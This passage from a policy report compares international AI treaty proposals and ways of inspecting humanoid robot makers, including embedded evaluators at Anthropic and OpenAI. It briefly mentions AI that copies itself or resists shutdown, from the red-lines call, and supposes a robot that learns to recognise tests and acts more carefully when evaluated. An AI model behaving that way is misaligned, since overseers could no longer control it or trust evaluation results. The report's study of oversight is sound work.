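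Driverless vehicle testing might be one such issue, since the United States, China and the EU have already voted for the same technical requirements. Humanoid robots would probably have to wait for a protocol, because governments have not yet agreed on how to test them.

Villalobos and Maas also criticise proposals for new AI institutions that rely on loose comparisons with existing ones and neglect treaty design. This is a fair objection to Chesterman's agency, which he describes only in outline. Jurisdictional certification, which Villalobos helped to develop, is more specific about enforcement but leaves most of the standards for later.

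### A halt to the most dangerous research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Its proposal, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would stop companies from developing it instead of requiring them to test it. (If Anyone Builds It is the website of a book by two of MIRI's leaders.)

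The restrictions on training depend on the number of operations:

- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the government must report the training to a new agency in advance and provide the code. The agency can refuse permission if it does not get enough access to the data.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³.

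The draft treaty would also restrict, and in some cases ban, research that makes frontier models more capable or AI chips more efficient. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

The treaty would bind states, which would have to enforce its limits on everyone in their territory. Inspectors from a new agency, the International Superintelligence Agency, would check that they did. After a breach, the agency's council could demand more monitoring, require a country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, member states could sabotage or bomb facilities, even in countries that had never joined.

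MIRI presents its draft treaty as an illustration and the numerical limits in it as guesses. An attack on another country's data centre could start a war, so a provision allowing one is reasonable only if AI is about as dangerous as MIRI believes. The risk of a humanoid robot falling on customers would not justify such a provision.

Under the draft, two-thirds of the agency's 15-member council could exempt activities that its director considers safe, and the draft's examples include self-driving vehicles. A similar exemption for humanoids would make them easier to develop, but it would not require any fall tests.

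### Two public appeals

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to agree on a list of prohibitions. According to the OECD, the organisers launched it on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters and over 50 organisations. By July 2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations supported it.

The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Robert Trager, who helped devise jurisdictional certification, also signed. OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as well.

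The call gives examples of possible prohibitions but does not endorse any particular one. They include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on AI that copies itself without permission, and on AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it. A prohibition could cover a use of AI or a system's behaviour. A treaty would bind states, and national regulators would license advanced systems, require audits and punish companies. An international body modelled on the IAEA could check compliance independently.

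The call demands an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. On 30 July 2026, the campaign's website listed six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no agreement. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February, but they report only a workshop there.

The campaign's plan for 2026 ends with a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by a group of ministers launching them. Even if this plan succeeded, governments would end the year just starting negotiations, without the enforceable agreement the campaign demands.

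Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies asked for less in the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which they published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The software developer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324.

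In the letter, the signatories ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that society may need the "option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). They want the ability to slow AI down if necessary (Fortune, 2026), so the letter itself imposes no restrictions.

Senior people at the companies signed the open letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and, again, Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

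Axios also reports that the signatories acknowledge that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. This supports the argument about competition, because the signatories work under that pressure. The claim is also convenient for companies, since it explains why they have not already slowed down. It concerns frontier models, so it is weaker evidence about robot makers.

### The proposals compared

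| Proposal | What it restricts | Trigger | Who is bound | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Large AI models, their developers and data centres | Computing power | States, and companies through national law | National regulators; the IAIO checks the states | National penalties; a state can lose its certificate and trade |
| Chesterman's agency | Some weapons, and uncontrollable or untraceable AI | Type of system | States | States, with help from the agency | Action by states; Security Council in emergencies |
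| Framework convention | Little at first; protocols add restrictions | Depends on the protocol | States that join | Depends on the treaty and protocols | Depends on the treaty and protocols |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large-scale training, large groups of chips and some research | Computing power or research topic | States, which must control everyone in their territory | A new international agency | Sanctions, with military action as a last resort |
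| Red-lines call | Uses and behaviours that governments still have to choose | A prohibited use or behaviour | States, and companies through national law | National regulators and an international body | National penalties |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | None | Nobody | Nobody yet | Nothing |

### One robot and three countries

Suppose a company based in country A designs a humanoid robot and trains its control software there, using 100 H100 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 × 10²³ operations at full speed. It builds the robot in country B and sells it to shops in country C without ever testing what happens when a child bumps into it. One of the robots then falls on a customer.

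Country C could keep the robot out under its own product law. An international agreement would help most if C had no experts to examine the robot, or if its market were too small for the company to care about.

Under jurisdictional certification, the company would not need a licence for the software, because training it took fewer than 10²⁴ operations. C's decision to admit the robot could still depend on where the company trained the software. C would refuse even a thoroughly tested robot if A had no certificate. If A had one, the robot could enter C without any fall tests, because the certificate would only cover A's oversight of frontier models.

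B's position is less clear. In one passage, Trager and colleagues would require every country in the supply chain to have a certificate, and that might include the country where the factory is. In another, they mention only the country where the company trained the AI. Under the second version, the company could build the robot in an uncertified country, or move its training to a certified one, without changing how it tested the robot.

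The agency Chesterman proposes would not cover the robot, because the robot is not a weapon, the shop can switch it off, and everyone knows who made it. Chesterman would leave the case to the three governments.

A framework convention would apply to the robot only through a protocol on robot testing. Such a protocol could require A to make its companies test exported robots as thoroughly as those sold at home. This would fill a gap in national safety laws. But A would have to accept the protocol, and it might refuse if its robot industry depended on cheap exports.

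MIRI's draft treaty would apply to the company's computers. Its 100 chips exceed the limit of 16, so they would have to be in a monitored facility, and A would have to report the training in advance. If the company had instead adapted another developer's model with the same amount of computing, the training would have been illegal without an exemption. In either case, the treaty would not require anyone to check whether the robot falls on people.

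The draft might cover the robots themselves, because it counts AI chips in the same place together. If each robot had a chip with a tenth of the capacity of an H100, more than 160 robots in one warehouse would exceed the limit. MIRI probably did not intend this, and the treaty's annexes could exclude such chips.

One example in the red-lines call comes close to a duty to test, because it would require companies to assess the effects of "child-facing" AI on children's rights before release and to monitor it afterwards. A humanoid in a toy shop might count as child-facing, but the example appears under manipulation and sexual abuse, so the assessment might not cover falls. The example about shutting AI down would not address falls either, because a humanoid that collapses as soon as someone cuts its power has still shut down immediately.

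"Pacing the Frontier" would not cover robots either. If governments slowed down frontier AI, robot makers that buy these models might have to wait longer for the next one, but they could still sell their current robots without more tests.

As written, none of the six proposals would reliably stop this robot. Computing power is a poor trigger for a rule on physical safety, because a 90-kilogram humanoid with simple software can crush a child just as badly as one running a frontier model. Better triggers would be the robot's weight, speed and strength, and whether it works among the public.

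Jurisdictional certification would be the easiest of the proposals to adapt, because its trade restrictions would work with other standards. The IAIO could certify countries that require a safety case for every heavy robot that works among the public, and C could refuse such robots from countries without this requirement. A careful company in A would have a reason to press its government for a proper testing law, because without one, both it and its careless rivals would lose their customers in C.

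## How an expert committee would check compliance

If a country required a safety case for every heavy robot, someone would still have to check whether the claims in it were true. The proposal gives this job to the supervisory committee. What the committee could achieve would depend on who appoints and pays its members, what companies must show them, whether they can run their own tests, how they decide, what they publish and whether they can stop a release. Existing international bodies differ widely on these points. Some send inspectors, some review how governments carry out their duties, and some only assess scientific evidence.

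### Nuclear inspectors

Most proposals for an AI inspectorate take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors are international staff, and member governments pay for them through the agency's budget. A board of 35 states approves the inspectors, and a state can refuse to admit a particular one.

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and they leave cameras and seals that show whether anybody has moved it. They can then compare the state's accounts with physical evidence. Robot inspectors could similarly drop a humanoid on a crash-test dummy and compare the measured force with the figure in the safety case.

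Until the 1990s, the inspectors mainly visited places that states had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and look for traces of undeclared work. A robot committee would have the same problem if companies chose which tests to report. For example, a maker could run a hundred fall tests and include only the best ten in its safety case, even if it described those ten accurately.

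Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish a state. They report to the agency's director general, and its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments could not agree on a response that worked, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

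Inspecting robots would be easier in one respect, because a committee could buy a robot in a shop and test it without asking the maker. Euro NCAP already does independent tests of this kind for cars. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Euro NCAP has published standardised crash ratings since 1997, and how carmakers take part voluntarily because a good rating helps sales. A bad rating can hurt sales, and Rover stopped making the Rover 100 soon after it did very badly in an early round of tests. But a committee could only buy and test a robot this way after its release, and the tests cannot reveal what the maker knew or which tests it skipped.

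### Reviews of governments

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, has audited governments since 1999. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions about subjects such as laws, pilot licences and accident investigation. They visit the national regulator and may also visit airlines or airports to see whether the regulator does its checks. ICAO publishes a score for each country and warns all other states if it finds a serious danger that the country has not dealt with.

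In 2015 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned that Thailand's regulator had not properly checked airlines before licensing them. Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and examined its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. ICAO did not ground any aircraft itself, but its audit had consequences because other countries used it to decide who could fly to their airports. A robot committee without powers of its own could have the same influence if countries tied market access to its findings.

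The committees that monitor human rights treaties have far fewer resources. The UN Human Rights Committee, for example, has 18 members. States elect them for four years, and they serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The UN covers their travel and living costs but pays them no salary. Governments send the committee reports on how they apply the treaty, campaign groups send their own information, and the members question officials in public before publishing recommendations. Many governments report years late. The draft UN treaty on business and human rights would create a committee of this type. For robots, its members would read a government's account of its testing law but would not see the robots tested.

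Committee members can also carry out inspections if governments let them. The UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture has 25 independent experts who visit prisons and police stations and speak to prisoners in private. A state accepts these visits when it joins the relevant treaty. In return, the report normally stays confidential unless the state agrees to publish it. Exchanging confidentiality for access makes sense for prisons, where the visits themselves can prevent abuse, but a shopkeeper choosing a robot would learn nothing from a confidential report.

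### Scientific panels

The UN also has a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint its members for three years, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence on the risks and benefits of AI without recommending particular policies, and it has no right to enter a company or demand documents. According to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the panel warned in July that governments might get the evidence they need to regulate AI only after the time for action had passed.

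Stokel-Walker also reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a Chinese-led group on "embodied AI" (AI in machines such as robots) at a summit that month. The group could help write the tests a committee would need, but it would not check whether a company had done them.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The experts advise the Commission on general-purpose AI models, can formally alert it to a model they consider dangerous, and can ask it to demand information from a developer. The Commission may then order an evaluation, appoint independent experts to carry it out and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

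Governments could copy the panel's division of work, although the panel does not deal with falling robots. Experts alert a public authority with legal powers, which decides what to do. The weakness is that the authority may do nothing, since the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | What they can examine | What they publish | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
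| IAEA inspectors | The agency, with its board's approval | Nuclear material and sites | Overall conclusions; details go to governments | Referral to the Security Council |
| ICAO auditors | ICAO | National regulators and their work | Scores and serious warnings | Other states restrict airlines |
| Human Rights Committee | States that joined the treaty | Reports from states and campaign groups | Recommendations | Public pressure |
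| UN panel on AI | General Assembly | Available research | Summaries of evidence | Nothing directly |
| EU panel on AI | European Commission | Research and information the Commission obtains | Mainly advice to the Commission | The Commission can restrict a model |

### Who picks the auditor and who pays

Companies have a strong interest in who examines them, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this matters. Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor check their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories for two years, randomly moving 233 to a new system and keeping the rest under the existing one.

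Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varies between factories), and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

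Because factories were assigned to the new system at random, this is strong evidence that the new rules caused the improvement. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the fee rather than the repeated measurements. The regulator could also close a factory, so the worst polluters had reason to fear an honest report. Honest reports about robots might have little effect if nobody had the power to act on them.

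Competition between testers can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million American vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they had failed, presumably because the owner could easily go elsewhere. The study was observational, so differences between neighbourhoods might explain part of the pattern, but the loss of customers gives stations an obvious motive to pass vehicles that should fail.

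These findings are relevant to the EU's notified bodies, which robot makers will choose and pay, and to the national authorities that approve driverless vehicles under the UN rules. If several bodies or authorities compete for the same companies, a strict one may lose business. A robot committee could avoid this by assigning examiners itself, paying them from a levy on all makers and repeating some of their tests.

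Industry can pay for inspections without choosing the inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and gets most of its budget from fees it charges the industry. The inspectors are government employees, and the commission moves them to another site within seven years to keep them from becoming too close to the staff they inspect.

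### How Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft

Regulators often lack the staff to examine everything, so they delegate some of the work to the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider does, but Boeing pays them. Delegation is normal in aviation, and most aircraft certified this way have been very safe.

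The 737 MAX was an exception. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, found that Boeing had been under commercial pressure to catch up with the rival Airbus A320neo. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Accident reports rarely find competition, a gap in the evidence and a compromised check in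 the same case, as this one did.

A robot maker could raise the force limit on a humanoid's arms after the examiner had read the safety case. So the committee would need to receive each new version of the important documents automatically, without relying on a company employee to decide that a change mattered.

After the first MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX, but it let flights continue while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed. China could ground the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did, because it did not treat the American certificate as final.

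### How often inspectors must catch a shortcut

In the two-maker example, a company gains 18 by cutting its tests, even after allowing for an expected accident cost of 12. That cost would have to rise above 30 to make full testing the better choice. A fine can supply the difference if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is more than 18:

chance of detection × fine > 18

| Chance of detection | The fine must exceed |
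|---|---|
| 10% | 180 |
| 30% | 60 |
| 60% | 30 |
| 90% | 20 |

The whole market is worth 100, so a fine of 180 is more than the two companies' combined sales. A start-up with assets of 60 could not pay it. It can lose at most 60, so no fine would deter it unless inspectors caught more than 30% of shortcuts.

The chance of detecting a shortcut in testing depends on how many models the committee examines and what its inspectors can see. Suppose they examine one new model in three. With full access to test records, they would find a shortcut in 90% of the models they examine that have one, so the overall chance of detection is 30%. If they see only documents the company selected, they might find it in 30% of those models, and the overall chance falls to 10%. Poor access would therefore triple the fine needed to deter shortcuts. The committee could instead restore the 30% chance by examining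 every model, but that would take three times as many inspections.

Full access would have to include the original test plan, later changes to it, and the raw data from every test, including failed and abandoned ones. Inspectors would also need to speak to engineers without a manager in the room. If Robert Gruendel's allegations against Figure AI are true, he had measured dangerous forces and reported them to managers, and an inspector could have learned this by interviewing him.

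Inspectors also need to repeat tests in unexpected conditions, because software can behave differently during an official test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only during that test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found much higher emissions when they measured them on the road. A humanoid could similarly be careful around crash-test dummies but less careful in a shop, even if nobody had programmed it to cheat, because it might have learned to recognise tests during training.

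The calculation assumes that inspectors never accuse a careful company. If they sometimes do, companies that test fully also risk a fine, so the deterrent depends on how much more likely a company is to be fined if it cheats. If inspectors have a 30% chance of catching a shortcut and a 10% chance of wrongly fining a company that tested fully, the difference is 20 percentage points, and the fine must exceed 90 instead of 60. Companies would therefore have good reason to ask for a right of appeal.

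Managers may also not respond as the formula predicts. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants took about as many risks when the maximum chance of losing everything was 90% as when it was 60%.

### Stopping a release

Even without the power to fine, a committee might be able to delay a robot's release until its maker finishes testing it. In the example, a company that the committee's inspectors caught cutting tests would launch after its careful rival and earn 20, instead of the 68 it would have earned undetected. Cutting tests would still earn more on average than finishing them unless the chance of detection was above 37.5%.

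Holding back the robot would not deter the company if its rival had also cut its tests and escaped detection. The company would earn 20 if caught, the same as if it had tested fully, and 38 if not caught. The power to stop a release would protect customers from the robots that inspectors caught, but the committee would also need fines to discourage companies from cutting their tests.

The committee's voting rule would affect how often it made the right decision. Suppose nine members each judge a robot correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would be right 98% of the time. If blocking a robot required a unanimous vote, the committee would block only 13% of dangerous robots. Requiring unanimity for approval instead would mean approving only 13% of safe robots, which could keep a useful care robot out of hospitals.

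Committee members who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes. If the company left out a test in which the robot fell on a dummy, all nine members might approve the robot. Adding members would not solve this problem, but giving one inspector access to the raw test data might.

The rules must also settle what happens if the committee runs out of time. If the maker can then sell the robot, it benefits from answering questions slowly. If the maker has to keep waiting, an understaffed committee could keep safe products off the market for months. A compromise could be to allow a limited release, for example in warehouses with trained staff, while the committee finishes its work.

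### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since September 2026, developers of frontier AI models have been trying voluntary close inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training methods were safe. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

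Anthropic already published long risk reports, but Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who can read only what the company publishes has the same problem as a nuclear inspector who can visit only declared sites.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, raised the question of independence. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Companies also chose and paid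 their auditors under Gujarat's old system, although Accenture's wider reputation may give it more to lose than a small local auditor had.

The next dispute was over the right to publish. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. But Reuters had seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

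Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms:

- Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
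- They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.
- Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can question these in public without revealing what they hide.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It is setting up three levels, and evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at this level by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

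METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, which provided little evidence about overall risk. A reviewer who had only the report could have noticed some of these weaknesses, but would have struggled to find out what it omitted.

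Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Even with very good access, six people may have a low chance of detecting violations if they can examine only a small part of the company, which would weaken deterrence.

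OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four groups will see some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. A six-person team from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks.

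thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can speak to only some employees and cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, whereas it had proposed a broader survey.

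The restrictions on interviews could be especially important. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the information was.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, employees who saw the dismissals might hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. The committee would therefore need rules that protect people who speak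 to its inspectors, as well as the right to interview them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that outsiders can tell how much to trust an audit. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. A six-week assessment is near the bottom of this scale. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is continuous, but it depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

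None of these evaluators can stop a release. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a stronger voluntary scheme, in which one auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers agree to pause if any model fails. Amodei has called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, in an earlier essay that The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that includes embedded evaluators. This would make it harder for a company to end the evaluators' access when it became inconvenient.

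### Trade secrets

Companies worry that inspectors will take valuable knowledge to rivals. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators and preventing evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. But an engineer may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, and an evaluator who has seen only one company cannot easily tell whether its practices are unusual.

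Evaluators often need information that companies want to protect. How a maker trained a humanoid to walk, for example, is commercially valuable, but it also helps explain why the robot falls. A committee could inspect such material on the company's premises without removing it. The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows a similar arrangement, called managed access, in which a state may cover sensitive equipment during a visit as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve.

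A committee could publish much of what the public needs to know about a robot without revealing any code, including how hard a humanoid hits the floor, how many hours it ran near people and how often it fell. These results might embarrass the maker, but that is a poor reason to keep them secret. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

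Disputes about redactions will still arise. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the attack on Hugging Face and removed non-public information, although the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. A committee could ask a judge or another neutral person to read the disputed passage and decide. This would be slower than letting the company choose, but neither side would decide its own case.

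Secrecy is harder to manage between rival countries. An American robot maker would probably not welcome a Chinese inspector, nor a Chinese maker an American one. Jurisdictional certification would avoid this problem by leaving inspections to each company's own government, but then nobody from outside the country would take part, and a government that wants its companies to beat foreign competitors may not inspect them thoroughly. An international committee could still buy the finished robot and test it.

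### Finding independent experts

The people who know most about humanoids mostly work for companies that make them. China's standards committee, for example, has founders of robot companies among its deputy directors. A few small groups, most of them nonprofits, evaluate frontier AI, and one of them, METR, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one organisation examines every company, a mistake in its methods could affect all the results.

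Strict rules on independence would further reduce the number of available experts. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. A committee that also excluded anyone who had worked for a robot maker in the past five years would lose many of the engineers who know where to look for problems. Without that exclusion, some members might be lenient toward a former employer or a company they hope to join.

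The committee could recruit some of its members from neighbouring fields. Specialists in car crashes know what forces injure a child, and aviation engineers know how to examine software that must not fail. A university researcher could give them some of the help they would need with robots that learn their behaviour from data. Salaries would matter too. If the committee covered only travel costs, as the human rights committees do, its members would need another income, which for a robotics engineer would often come from a robot company.

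People with industry ties could also advise the committee without voting. Atharv Kolhar, the test engineer at Figure AI, could not judge robots made by Figure or its competitors, but he could suggest which tests to ask for. Members with no stake in the outcome could then decide whether the results were good enough.

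## Why governments and companies disagree about binding rules

An expert committee can inspect a robot maker only if governments give it the power to do so, and many governments and companies oppose this. Some object to any binding rule on testing, while others object only to an international one.

### The case against binding rules

Opponents argue that binding rules keep useful machines from people who need them. A year of extra tests on a robot that helps frail people out of bed can allow injuries that the robot would have prevented. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation of AI "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

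Rules can also favour large companies, because a test programme costs about the same however many robots the maker sells. A $3 million programme would add $300 to the cost of each robot for a company that sells 10,000, but $30,000 for one that sells 100, which is more than twice the price of a $14,000 humanoid.

Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, websites quickly dropped some of their outside technology suppliers and tended to keep the biggest. The market for these suppliers became 17% more concentrated within a week, though the overall effect had faded by the end of the year.

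An international rule also raises a problem of sovereignty. If a national regulator keeps a good care robot out of hospitals, voters can elect a government that will change the policy, but they have no such power over an international committee. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

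Finally, a rival may sign the rules and ignore them. A country that obeyed would then lose sales and, if the technology had military uses, perhaps some of its security. AI companies often make this argument. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri reports. In August 2026 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Both companies would benefit from lighter regulation, so the argument needs close examination, though it could still be right.

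### The case for shared rules

Supporters reply that without shared rules, a cautious country puts its own companies at a disadvantage, as in the two-maker example when only one country required full testing. A law that binds both companies removes that disadvantage.

Shared rules could also help small companies, which may do worst when every country regulates differently. If ten countries each required their own $3 million test programme, a maker would have to spend $30 million to sell in all of them. With one common programme, it would spend $3 million.

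Supporters can also answer the objection about sovereignty. A small country that imports all its robots already depends on decisions by foreign companies and governments that its voters cannot remove. A seat in an international forum would give it at least some influence.

A government's choice differs somewhat from a company's because some of the people a robot injures are its own citizens. In the two-maker example, a company that cuts its tests gains 18 but pays only 12 of the 40 in expected damage, so other people bear the remaining 28. If they all live in the maker's country, the country loses 28 so that its company can gain 18. Its government should then require full testing whatever other governments do.

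The result changes if the company exports. Once more than about 36% of the uncompensated damage falls on foreigners, the maker's country gains more than it loses by letting the company test less. A treaty is therefore most useful for exported robots, which Chinese safety standards, for example, do not normally cover. Importing countries have the opposite interest, and those with large markets can protect themselves by setting conditions for sale.

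### Does giving up regulation buy security?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, challenges the argument about rivals. He calls the claim that a country must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". For the sake of argument, he accepts that the aim is national security and asks whether deregulation achieves it. The claim depends on three assumptions: that the lead will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that racing ahead makes the country safer overall. Abiri argues that all three are false.

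On the first assumption, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a rival can catch up that fast, a country that gives up its safeguards gains only a brief advantage. But a small gap between chatbots does not rule out a larger one elsewhere. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

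A lead in robots may also last longer than one in software. Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoids, and a rival would need years to build similar factories and find suppliers. Abiri's point about rapid copying is therefore weaker for robots than for the AI models he mainly discusses.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation, and claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". That claim is exaggerated, since both companies also benefited from subsidies and cheaper batteries, but it is partly true. In 2024 Tesla earned about $2.8 billion by selling regulatory credits to carmakers that needed them to meet emissions rules. Abiri also cites a research review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

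An emissions standard creates demand for a new kind of car, whereas a rule requiring fall tests mostly adds time and expense to a robot the company has already designed. The company recovers that cost only if the test prevents accidents, reassures cautious buyers or lets it sell in several markets at once. Evidence from environmental law is therefore encouraging, but it does not show how much a testing rule would slow a robot maker down.

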